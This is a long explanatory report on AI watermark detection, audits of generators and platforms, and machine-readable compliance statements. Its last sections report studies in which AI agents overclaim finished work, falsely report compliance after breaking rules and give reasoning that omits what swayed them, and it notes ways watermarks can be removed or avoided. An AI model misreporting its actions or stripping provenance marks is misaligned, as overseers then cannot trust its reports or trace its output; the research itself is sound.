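Tests of text watermarks after editing are hard to compare because researchers use different text lengths, edits and error rates. The studies reviewed in *Watermarks Without Verification* still agree on the general pattern. A text watermark usually survives light edits if enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing by a second model weakens it substantially, and translation removes it.

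Detectors can also miss marked text when too much unmarked text surrounds it. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TextSeal*, using a watermark they developed at Meta. They placed a marked 400-token answer inside Wikipedia articles of increasing length. Tests that averaged the score over the whole document no longer found the watermark at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. A detector that also searched for marked stretches still found it with confidence at 12,000 tokens, where only 3.3% of the text was marked.

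Because this detector tests many stretches of text, it needs stronger evidence from each. In an 8,000-token document, it detected the watermark when the researchers split the 400 marked tokens into up to three pieces, but not when they split them into five pieces of about 80 tokens each. The researchers had chosen generation settings that strengthen the signal. A news site that mixes short AI-written paragraphs into its own reporting could therefore escape detection without intending to.

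### A monitor that scans a million texts

Google expects automated systems to check most of what people share on the web. At that scale, the proportion of content that is marked matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

Suppose a monitor scans a million texts of 200 tokens each, 10% of them marked, with the 39% detection rate and 1% false positive rate from the test on Gemma and Llama. It flags 39,000 of the 100,000 marked texts and misses 61,000. It also wrongly flags 9,000 of the 900,000 unmarked texts, so about 81% of its 48,000 flags are correct.

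If 1% of the texts are marked, the monitor flags 3,900 marked texts and 9,900 unmarked ones, so only about 28% of its flags are correct.

These results depend heavily on the false-positive rate. Sander and colleagues tested their watermark on 6,000 answers in five languages, averaging about 150 tokens each, and detected 63.3% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares that result with the others, again for a million items.

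| Test result applied | Share marked | Found | Missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens: 39% found, 1% false positives | 10% | 39,000 | 61,000 | 9,000 | 81% |
| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens: 39% found, 1% false positives | 1% | 3,900 | 6,100 | 9,900 | 28% |
| TextSeal, short answers: 63.3% found, 0.1% false positives | 1% | 6,330 | 3,670 | 990 | 86% |
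| SynthID-O, altered images: 99.98% found, 0.1% false positives | 1% | 9,998 | 2 | 990 | 91% |

Even the image detector, which misses almost no marked images, would be wrong in one of every eleven flags if only 1% of images were marked. An operator can't lower the SynthID-Text detector's false-positive rate to 0.1% and keep the 39%, because raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more marked texts.

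A negative result from the text detector is weak evidence that a text is unmarked. In the first row of the table, a text has a 10% chance of being marked before the scan and still has about a 6% chance if the monitor doesn't flag it. The same calculation gives much stronger evidence for images, where an unflagged picture is very unlikely to have been watermarked unless someone has removed the watermark.

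These figures also depend on the false-positive rate being what the operator believes it is. Sander and colleagues checked their detector's rate on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and it never exceeded the intended one. That is a good test for encyclopedia prose, but it does not show whether the rate is higher for local news, which repeats the same names and official phrases, or for a language like Arabic, which appeared in the test above.

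### Text that a person wrote and a model edited

A detector can correctly find a watermark in an article that a person wrote, because even a model's grammar corrections can leave one. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that few error rates have been published for such text. A detector's false-positive rate describes text with no watermark, and its true-positive rate usually describes text written entirely by a model. An edited draft falls between the two. The TextSeal experiment comes close to testing this case, but it used human writing with whole watermarked blocks inserted, whereas a model editing a draft may change a few words in every sentence.

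In theory, a chatbot should leave a weak watermark when it lightly corrects an article and a strong one when it rewrites the article freely. A chatbot making corrections usually writes the whole article out again, so the watermark could influence any token. But where it copies the original sentence, the next token is almost certain and adds almost no signal. A regulator can't assume that this holds for a particular product, and a long article might contain enough tokens for even a weak signal to pass the threshold.

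An authority could test how often the detector flags work that needed no mark, which neither the false-positive rate nor the true-positive rate shows. It would take articles that people wrote before chatbots existed, ask the system to correct some and rewrite others, and count the flags in each group.

### The objection to an "AI-generated" label

In *Beyond AI-Generated Labels*, Germani and Spitale accept hidden watermarks as a way to find bots, spam and other bulk automated content. They object when a platform turns the hidden signal into a visible "AI-generated" label on a single piece of work. In one of their examples, a newsroom uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while its editors choose, rewrite and check everything. It is unclear which part of that work the label would describe. In another, an artist generates a first sketch and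 paints over it by hand, but a durable watermark would still attribute the finished picture to the model.

They also worry that readers will judge accuracy by the label, even though an AI-written summary of the ballot question may be correct and a person may have written a false claim about the town's finances. Readers who learn to distrust labelled content may also learn to trust unlabelled content, which would benefit anyone whose tools add no mark.

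Their claim that watermarks tend to work in an all-or-nothing way, and so cannot show degrees of AI involvement, goes too far. It is true of a yes-or-no verdict, but the score behind the verdict falls gradually as people replace marked words, and a detector like TextSeal's can show which passages contain the signal. They also compare AI tools to cameras and word processors, but concede that generative tools can suggest and combine material in a way the older tools could not. Because of that difference, readers may want to know about a system's role even when a person approved every sentence.

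Germani and Spitale are still right that a score measures how much of the signal remains, not how much thinking a person did. Someone may spend a week directing a system and leave its wording untouched, while someone else may lightly reword a draft they never checked. They would rather have authors explain how they used AI. This would tell readers more, but it depends on authors being honest, and a monitor can't check such explanations for a million texts.

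### Uses that fit the error rates

A regulator can treat a watermark flag as a reason to ask about an article without automatically labelling it. The flag becomes much stronger evidence when the regulator checks more than one text.

Suppose the regulator checks 20 articles from the news site, each about 200 tokens long, with the same 39% detection rate and 1% false positive rate. If none of the articles is marked, the detector will flag three or more in about one in a thousand such checks. If all 20 are marked, it will flag at least three more than 99% of the time. A detector that misses most marked articles can therefore distinguish quite well between a site that never uses the system and one that publishes its output every day.

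The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that editing hasn't lowered the detection rate. Passages repeated across articles make the errors dependent, so the regulator should remove them before running the test. The number of sites scanned also matters, because among 10,000 sites that never use the system, about ten would get three or more flags.

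## What audits of deployed systems and platforms have found

If the regulator runs the town-hall picture through several detectors and none finds a mark, that result gives it no case against the image app. A person may have made the picture, the app may not yet have had a duty to mark it, or the news site's software may have destroyed the mark. OpenAI adds that a file with no marks may still come from one of its products, if that product or export route doesn't support them. A missing watermark in the article has even more innocent explanations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says text from Claude may show no watermark if it is short, heavily edited, paraphrased or translated.

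An auditor checking whether a provider marks its outputs therefore needs a known-origin test, which removes doubt about when the system made each file and what has happened to it since.

### How many outputs to test

Suppose an authority generates 300 pictures with one app and finds a mark in every one. If the app left a share *p* of its pictures unmarked, the chance of seeing no failures would be

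(1 − *p*)^300

With *p* = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so the authority can be 95% confident that the app leaves fewer than about 1% of its pictures unmarked. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of outputs, so 30 outputs with no failures give a limit of about 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the conditions that the authority sampled. A reporter at The Decoder found that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its signed metadata when saved with the download button, but had none when saved with a right-click and "Save as". A test of 300 videos saved with the button would have missed this failure. When each route either always keeps the mark or always drops it, testing ten outputs on each of 30 routes is more useful than testing 300 on one. Routes could differ by app, subscription plan,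 file format or way of saving. Ten marked outputs only put a route's unmarked rate below about 26%, but a route that never keeps the mark would fail all ten tests.

Text is harder to audit because detectors miss many marked passages. In the test of SynthID-Text on two open models, the detector found 39% of marked 200-token passages. If a chatbot marked everything and its detector performed equally well, an authority would expect about 117 detections in 300 passages. That number would fall to about 111 if the chatbot left 5% of passages unmarked, but chance alone often moves the count by more than six. Longer passages would help, but the authority would still need to know how often the detector flags text known to be marked, and for a commercial chatbot only the provider can supply such text.

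A negative result on a picture is similarly ambiguous, since the app may have left out the mark or the detector may have missed it. The ambiguity matters less legally, because Article 50(2) requires outputs to be both marked and detectable. Either failure therefore counts against the provider, subject to what is technically feasible.

### Fifty image generators in 2025

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators before the duty to mark applied. They chose them from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They generated at least two images with each system, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead.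 They then examined the metadata, ran C2PA's checking tool and the two watermark detectors they could obtain, and read the providers' documentation and any published code.

Nineteen of the 50 audited systems (38%) had machine-readable marks, and five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models in their own products had marks, compared with 11 of the other 40.

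Of the 50 systems, 12 used metadata and 8 used a watermark. The metadata followed the C2PA standard in five systems. Only Google's Gemini used both metadata and a watermark, and its metadata did not follow C2PA. So none of the 50 showed the combination of signed metadata and a watermark that the Code now requires for images.

Model makers often marked images on their own platforms, but systems that other companies built on those models often lacked marks. Only two of the ten systems on Hugging Face had one. If the town-hall picture came from a small company's app running another company's model, the regulator can't assume that it contains the model maker's watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues would prefer to put robust watermarks into the models themselves, because only a few companies make advanced models and those companies could enforce marking through their licence terms.

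The 38% is a share of systems, not of images. An obscure app counts as much as ChatGPT, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher. The team may also have undercounted, because it could not look for watermarks whose detectors were not public, and the way it had to save some images may have removed their metadata. On the other hand, it counted marks based only on a provider's documentation. The team also checked only two images per system. Even if both had a mark, the system could be leaving as many as 78% of its images unmarked, at the 95% confidence level used above.

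Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems added one, but users of five of those could remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. That leaves four systems, or 8%. Rijsbosch and colleagues treat the companies as deployers as well as providers, so they judge this figure against the deepfake rule. But a news site can add its own label when the generator doesn't, so the 8% is weak evidence of how many deepfakes reach the public without a label.

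Only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face came from a provider listed in an EU country. National authorities will therefore often have to investigate companies that have no office nearby. A known-origin test suits these cases because anyone with an account can run it. The team has published its checking software for reuse.

### Detectors and who can query them

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors soon after the EU's rules and California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. They examined 13 companies with large audiences in California, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok. They found a dedicated public detector for only six. In 243 tests, only one detector recognised every image made with its own company's tool.

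Indicator said the seven missing detectors appeared to breach current law. That may be right in California, because the Act applied immediately to providers with at least a million users. In the EU, providers of older systems had until 2 December, so a company without a detector in August could still have been within the law. Of the Code's roughly 190 signatories, 82 signed the section that commits them to building a detector.

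Academics and journalists ran these audits, and neither can rule that a company broke the law. An authority could gather evidence about a company's general practice by repeating the tests with its own accounts, keeping the original files and signed detection results, and asking the company to explain each failure.

EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters, compared the detectors that appeared or expanded over the summer. The table adds Anthropic's text detector.

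| Detector | Who can query it | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anyone, through Gemini, Chrome or Google Search; early testers and journalists also have a dashboard | Images, audio and video made with Google's tools | Files up to 100 MB; heavy compression or editing can defeat it |
| OpenAI | Anyone, on a public page; developers through an API | Images and audio made with OpenAI's tools | No video; misses images from before OpenAI began watermarking |
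| Meta | Anyone, on a public page | Images, audio and video made with Meta's tools | Videos up to 50 MB; weak on cropped images |
| TikTok | Anyone, on a preview page | Images and video made with the tools of its owner, ByteDance | Images up to 20 MB, video up to 100 MB |
| Anthropic, for text | Approved organisations | Text from Claude models that carry the watermark | Unreliable on short or heavily edited text |

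(An API is an interface through which one program can query another, which is what an automated monitor needs.)

Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for images, but each company's detector covers only content from that company's tools. A regulator therefore has to query both detectors, because Gemini may return a negative answer for a picture made with ChatGPT even if the picture contains a readable SynthID watermark.

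The two companies' tools also return results in different forms. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's page reports each signal it finds, and draws no conclusion about the file's origin if it finds none. The most accessible way to use Google's tool is to upload a file to Gemini and ask in conversation whether AI made it. This is convenient for a resident, but a regulator needs a fixed form of answer to file. It may also encourage people to ask chatbots that have no detector behind them. The Decoder shows xAI's chatbot, Grok, attributing an AI-generated video to a fictional programme called "Sora News" and concluding that the video was authentic.

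Google's published text detector can use two thresholds to classify text as "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain". According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, the companies' public interfaces show only a verdict, so a regulator can't tell a picture that barely passed the threshold from one that passed easily.

OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it was extending its marks to text in the EU. According to the vendor blog Vappingo, only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the text detector at first. The blog also reports that developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can switch on text watermarking, which is off by default. If so, an audit of ChatGPT would not show whether the many other products that run on the same models watermark their text.

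The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports that Reuters generated 40 pictures with Muse Image, Meta's image generator, and submitted them to Meta's detector, which identified all 40. When Reuters cropped the pictures to about a third or a half of their size, the detector missed 55% of them.

With only 40 pictures, the miss rate for crops like these could plausibly be from 40% to 70%, and the rate for untouched pictures could be as high as 7%. The difference is still far too large to be chance. Meta responded that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal, although it had promised on its website that the tool would work after a crop. An authority that tested only untouched files could not have discovered that the tool misses cropped pictures. The news site's software, which resized the town-hall picture, may well have cropped it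 too.

### What platforms do with marks

Social platforms may remove a mark that was intact when the file left the generator. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained signed metadata naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, a label reading "Altered or synthetic content" that didn't mention AI and appeared in a description they had to open.

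One video is a tiny sample, but software that strips the metadata from one ordinary upload probably does the same to most. The reporters could attribute the loss to the platforms because they had checked the metadata just before uploading. A regulator who finds a video without metadata on a platform can't tell whether the platform removed it.

To test whether platforms label AI content, Indicator made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In its audit, published in October 2025, the platforms had correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

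Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Much of the failure came from incompatible metadata. IPTC explains that Meta declared AI generation in a field of the ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI put the declaration in a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field, and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both, but its software could not interpret the more complex manifests that Google used. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. IPTC recommends that generators put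 the declaration in both places.

The two best platforms got the same score because each could read the marks of two of the three generators. If half of the test files had come from Meta, LinkedIn's score would have fallen to about 50% with the same software. The audit is therefore good evidence of which combinations of generator and platform work, but its percentages don't estimate how much of the AI content on a platform is labeled. Indicator also found that the upload device affected the outcome, which gives auditors another condition to vary.

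A missing label doesn't prove that a platform failed to read the mark. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An outside auditor who posts files can see what a platform displays and whether the downloadable copy still contains the metadata, but not what the platform's systems recorded.

Few of these failures would breach the AI Act, which doesn't require a platform to preserve marks on content it merely hosts. A California law signed in October 2025 goes further and obliges large platforms to make any information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available". The regulator in the town-vote case should ask the news site for the file that the image app exported, because any copy the site posted on Instagram can't show whether the app marked the picture.

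### The rollout of Claude's watermark

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026. On 12 August, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had begun to mark Claude's text and images. Two days later, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) described the text watermark as a feature of "future Claude models". An auditor who tested Claude's text that week might therefore have found no watermark, and this might not have been a breach, because the transition period may have covered all the models then in use.

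Anthropic chose to apply the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to restrict it by region. It promised that readers would not notice a difference, that the text would contain no hidden characters, and that users would not pay for extra tokens.

Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. The Commission doesn't require a mark on translations, so if the news site had Claude translate a report from abroad, the regulator could find a strong watermark in an article that didn't need one.

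According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, thousands of people joined online discussions of the watermark within days, and their most common complaint was that it would make Claude's code worse. Others suspected that it secretly identified users. Some said it was useless because anyone could remove it, while others said it was inescapable. Tests on edited text contradict the extreme form of both claims. Within a week, more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked a program advertised as removing the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

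Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions. Some feared that if a detector found the watermark in their own writing, others would assume AI had done all the work. That concern is reasonable because a person's own text can carry the watermark after Claude edits it.

Anthropic then extended the watermark to older models. One version of its list showed four older models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) with only one of the three kinds of marking support. That version gave 10 November as the date for completing part of the rollout on Amazon's cloud service. The latest version lists 19 models, all with at least some support for text watermarks.

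Six of the 19 models (the four above, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.6) come with a warning that their text may not reliably carry the watermark if someone changes the temperature or either of two related settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Developers who build their own products on Claude may change these settings. An authority could detect the watermark in all of 300 long texts generated with one of these models at the default settings, but that would not show whether the watermark is reliable in a product that uses a different temperature.

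Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection API. The detector is now in what Anthropic calls a private preview. Regulators, the media and other kinds of organisation named in the Code can apply to use it. Selected companies that have to check their own Claude outputs can also use it, but the general public cannot. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker to look for its signed metadata in files.

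### What outsiders can check about a deployed watermark

*Watermarks Without Verification* sorts the claims that Anthropic, its critics and other providers made about text watermarks by the evidence needed to settle them. Outsiders can test only one of the disputed claims on Claude itself, which is that Claude adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anyone can check this by inspecting a text character by character and reading the token count from the public interface. People who did so found nothing that contradicted Anthropic.

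Testers can't check other claims without the provider's help. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's answers. The tests on two open models can't confirm this for Claude, whose settings may differ. Testers would need answers from the same Claude model with the watermark on and off, which only Anthropic can produce. To measure how much editing the watermark survives, they would need a detector that returns a score, to show the effect of each edit.

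A third group of claims would remain unsettled even if the provider released all of its outputs. The main example is the dispute over whether Anthropic uses a separate key for each customer. Settling it would require inspecting the company's keys, and no accredited body exists to do that.

The paper proposes five remedies:

1. Providers release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score and thresholds.
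2. Providers disclose how strongly they apply the watermark, whether they switch it off for predictable text such as code, and how much of their output this leaves unmarked.
3. Accredited auditors inspect how providers manage their keys. Detectors have published error rates, and people can dispute a result without depending on the provider alone.
4. Everyone tests watermarks under one protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
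5. A common interface lets a user submit a text and get a scored answer from each provider's detector.

Providers could do the first two on their own. The others need an auditor, a standard and a forum that no single company can create, although the AI Act allows the Commission to impose common rules if it finds the Code inadequate.

Regulators are in a somewhat better position with companies that have signed the Code than the paper suggests. A market surveillance authority can already request access to a signatory's marking and detection solutions, and it could ask for matched outputs too, though the Code doesn't mention them. The Code's deadline of 2 February 2027 for interoperable detection covers part of the fifth remedy, but it doesn't require detectors to return a score.

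The second remedy, publishing the settings, could help developers avoid watermarks, a drawback the paper plays down. Anthropic's warning about temperature, for example, tells developers how to get text that may have no watermark. The paper argues that publishing the settings would not make watermarks easier to remove, because the attacks that succeed don't rely on them. Disclosure still seems worthwhile, because a developer could find the gap by accident, while an authority that had not read the warning would probably test the six models at their default settings and never discover it.

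## Machine-readable statements that a rule was followed

A compliance statement is a machine-readable claim by a system or its operator that it followed a named rule. For example, the news site could try to show that it qualifies for the exemption for reviewed text by adding `human_reviewed: true` to the article's metadata. The AI company's marks can't show whether anyone did the review.

| Statement | Who writes it | When | What a monitor can query |
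|---|---|---|---|
| Policy identifier attached to an output | The operator's software | When the system produces the output | Which policy and version the operator claims to have applied |
| Safety-filter result code | The provider's filter | Before or just after generation | What the filter flagged, if anything |
| "Human reviewed" field | The publisher's software, usually after an editor ticks a box | Before publication | The value and, if the format has room for them, a name and a time |
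| Agent's record of its own actions | The agent, or the software that runs it | During the task or at the end | Each action and its claimed result |
| Model's stated reason for a decision | The model | With the decision, or later if someone asks | The wording of the reason |

In every row, the statement comes from the party whose conduct is in question or from that party's software. The rows differ in what the statement would prove if true. A filter code of "no violation found" can be accurate even when the output breaks the rule, because the filter may have missed the violation. A "human reviewed" field could come from an editor who read every line or from a default setting that nobody changed.

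### Two published formats

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies an AI agent and sets out what the agent may do, what it must refuse, and when it must ask a person. The file also lists the evidence the system must log. This is one company's proposal, illustrated with scenarios from banking, medicine and defence.

The core of a card is a list of rules. Each has a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. In the banking scenario, an agent may make a payment on its own if the customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the amount is at most 2,000 and the payee isn't new, among other conditions. A risk score of 0.70 or more sends the payment to a person. When the agent acts, the system logs the rule it applied and the values behind it. A record built from the scenario's fields could look like this:

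```
timestamp:            2026-09-21T09:12:04Z
policy_version:       1.2.0
action_rule_id:       AR-PAY-ALLOW-LOWRISK
kyc_status:           PASS
risk_score:           0.31
device_trust_level:   0.8
sanctions_hit:        false
first_time_payee:     false
amount:               450
outcome:              allow
```

(`kyc_status` is the result of the identity check that banks call "know your customer".)

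Before deployment, a validator checks that the card has all ten required sections, uses only the permitted effects, and keeps logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. The listed checks don't look for gaps between the rules. Mavračić prints three of the banking rules, and none covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee, which is too large for automatic approval but triggers neither escalation nor refusal. The full card may have another rule for this payment, but if it doesn't, the validator would still accept the card.

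*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) covers whole systems instead of single actions. An AI product may contain a model from one company and datasets from several others, and no single party knows enough to judge whether the result complies with the AI Act. Each supplier therefore fills in a card about its own component, and the provider fills in one about the finished product. The entries are mostly yes-or-no values or numbers. A program checks them against if-then rules that encode the Act, and predicts whether the product complies.

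The provider's card has a group of entries on Article 50, so a market surveillance authority could run the program on the image app in the town-vote case. But the prediction depends on what the provider entered. If the app's maker falsely claims to mark every picture, the program can't detect it because it doesn't examine the pictures. Marino and colleagues leave to future work both tools for verifying the entries and measurements of the predictions' accuracy. They mention that a third party could run the evaluation itself and sign the result, as Hugging Face has done for some model scores.

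### Form, consistency and truth

A monitor that receives the payment record can check three things about it.

An automated monitor can check the *form* of the record by comparing it with a schema, a template that lists the required fields and the values each may take. For instance, the risk score has to be a number.

It can check *consistency* by comparing the record with other records. The score of 0.31 is below the limit in the rule the agent cited, so the outcome fits the policy. The bank's ledger should show a payment of 450 at about the same time.

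Checking *truth* means finding out whether the customer really passed the identity check. If the agent wrote `PASS` without running the check, the record has the right form and the payment still fits the rule. Software may detect this if the identity-checking service keeps its own log and that log has no entry for the customer. If no such log exists, or the agent writes it too, the false record is consistent with all the data available to the monitor.

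*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tested which faults a schema can detect by checking a record's form. Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented decision records, each copy with a single fault. The schema rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route for a challenge were all empty. Brandes chose the faults, so the test doesn't estimate how often real records are defective. It does support the paper's statement that "a false record passes every check", since nothing in a schema refers to the event that the record describes.

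According to Brandes, a "human reviewed" field can also obscure whether the record is specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge, and whether the decision was right. An editor may truthfully record that they reviewed the article and still have missed a false figure about the town's finances.

Missing records are a harder problem than false ones. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues on claims such as "a person approves every external email". If only the audited company writes the log, a record of 500 approved emails is consistent with that claim but can't show that nobody sent a 501st without approval. Zhao and colleagues propose that the parties agree beforehand on the policy, the scope, the relevant records, who writes them and how to decide. The claim can then be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable.

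### A public database of moderation decisions

The EU already collects machine-readable statements about conduct on a large scale. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, hides it or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms also file these statements in the European Commission's public Transparency Database. The form has fields for the kind of content, the rule it broke, the restriction, the relevant dates, and whether software found the content or made the decision.

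Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024. They compared the statements with the transparency reports that the same law requires from the platforms, and found that the largest contradictions concerned automation.

| Platform | In its transparency report | In the database |
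|---|---|---|
| X | Automated means accounted for 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts | No automation |
| Instagram | Software removed 98% of the content taken down | No fully automated decisions |
| Facebook | Software removed 94% of the content taken down | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | Software removed 45% of the content taken down, excluding advertisements | 95% removed automatically |

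The reports and the database cover periods that only partly overlap, so their figures needn't match exactly. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, may also have understood the question differently, calling the decisions "partially" automated because people assess the accuracy of its software. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading, since no person takes part in the individual decision. A clearer definition of the field could resolve this kind of dispute.

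The entries from X are harder to explain. According to the database, X dealt with every item on the day it appeared, entirely by hand, and 99.8% of the items were synthetic media, the database's term for content such as AI-generated images. X's own report listed violent speech and abuse as the most common violations in content. A researcher who used the content-type field to count AI fakes on X would therefore probably get a meaningless number. X also reported 2.05 million actions in 54 days but filed only 466,400 statements in 100 days. Most of the 2.05 million were actions against accounts for spam and platform manipulation, so some of the gap may come from what X thought it had to file.

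*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. Every platform filled in the required fields. X still reported no delay, and 99% of its latest statements still recorded purely manual moderation. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never used the optional fields. On average, the platforms put 43% of their statements in a vague category called "scope of platform service" in the first period and 41% a year later.

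On one day in May 2024, TikTok also filed more than 12,000 statements in which the date of moderation came before the date of publication. These were only about 0.1% of its statements for that day, but a one-line rule could have rejected them on arrival, so the database was not applying some of the checks that software can do.

Detailed entries were useful in one case. LinkedIn's moderation rose sharply in September 2024. The company had chosen the specific category for elections and civic discourse, so Tessa and colleagues could see that it was removing comments with election misinformation about 45 days after people posted them. They could not explain most of the other peaks because the statements for those peaks were too general.

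Instagram's figures disagree even for closed accounts, which should be easy to count. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, found 17.99 million account terminations in the company's third transparency report but 12.56 million in the database for the same period. In the next period the report had the lower figure, 18.46 million against 23.72 million in the database, so missing database entries can't explain both differences. Instagram used "termination" in one place and "restriction" in the other, which may explain part of the mismatch. Sekwenz and colleagues also quote Instagram's own risk assessment, according to which the company generated some database entries afterwards from logs rather than directly from the moderation process.

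The form may cause some of the vagueness. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with the platforms' terms and conditions and found that the catch-all category overlaps with specific ones, so a platform often has several plausible categories to choose from. The evidence on how the categories fit real rules is weaker, because it comes from a classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator. Brandes tested the form against ten questions that a decision record should answer and found that it covers four in full, two in part and four not at all, including how to challenge the decision. In 18 of 25 real statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule.

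These audits compared one company document with another, or with what is physically plausible. None of them checked the statements against the posts themselves, which the database doesn't contain. Comparing two documents can show that they can't both be right, but not which one is wrong. Pinterest's documents agreed best in the first audit, which could mean that Pinterest was accurate or that it made the same mistake twice.

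### What models report about themselves

There is usually no other record against which to check a model's stated reason, so researchers have to set up tests. They often plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its written reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. These tests usually show that models don't always disclose the hint, as Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later work, including a test in which three reasoning models (models trained to write out their thinking before they answer) were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That test used only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user.

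*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. For example, a model might agree that the first of two rivers is longer than the second, then agree in a separate conversation that the second is longer than the first. At least one of its arguments must be unsound, even if it looks convincing on its own. Reasoning models did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful. A regulator who has only one decision and one stated reason can't make this comparison.

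Agents are easier to test because researchers can compare an agent's report with a log of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, agents wrote misleading reports in 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the unread files. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

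*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) comes closest to testing compliance statements, because it sorts the final reports of agents that had just broken a rule. The six models that broke rules most often produced 119 of these reports. The agent falsely claimed to have complied in 49 of them, described what it had done without calling it a violation in 44, and disclosed the violation in 24. The remaining two reports did not mention the violation.

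Models varied widely in how often they falsely reported compliance. Gemma 4 26B did so in 12 of 20 cases and Gemma 4 31B in four of 20. Qwen 3.8 27B made no false reports in ten cases and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made none in five, but with only five cases the true rate could be as high as 45%. The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose it least, so a monitor that relied on disclosures would underestimate how often the worst models broke rules.

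A high success rate can make an agent's statements look more informative than they are. *CURA* (2026) gave 361 computer tasks to two agents. When the stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, claimed to have finished a task, it was right 80.7% of the time. But it solved 290 of the 361 tasks, or 80.3%, so a monitor that assumed success every time would have been right almost as often. When the weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, claimed to have finished a task, it was right only 44.9% of the time. But it solved just 31.3% of the tasks, so its claims were more informative than the stronger agent's. It also declared failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did. *CURA* concludes that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but a comparison of two agents that probably differ in many other ways is weak evidence for that.

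Asking a model in advance how it behaves doesn't solve the problem. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical, not ideal, behaviour and then observed them at work. In 96.4% of the answers, the models claimed to admit mistakes explicitly when correcting themselves, but on average they did so in 22.9% of the observed cases. Some answers were unflattering, however, as models also often reported that they kept to constraints inconsistently.

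### When a statement is worth requiring

Even a false compliance statement can be useful to a regulator, because it commits someone to a version of events. US administrative law relies on this kind of commitment. Brandes recounts that courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, which it may later elaborate on but not add to. Nothing so strict applies to a news site, but a dated statement still makes it harder for the site to change its story once a regulator starts asking questions. This works only if the site writes the statement at the time and can't replace it unnoticed. A signature helps with both, within the limits of any signed metadata.

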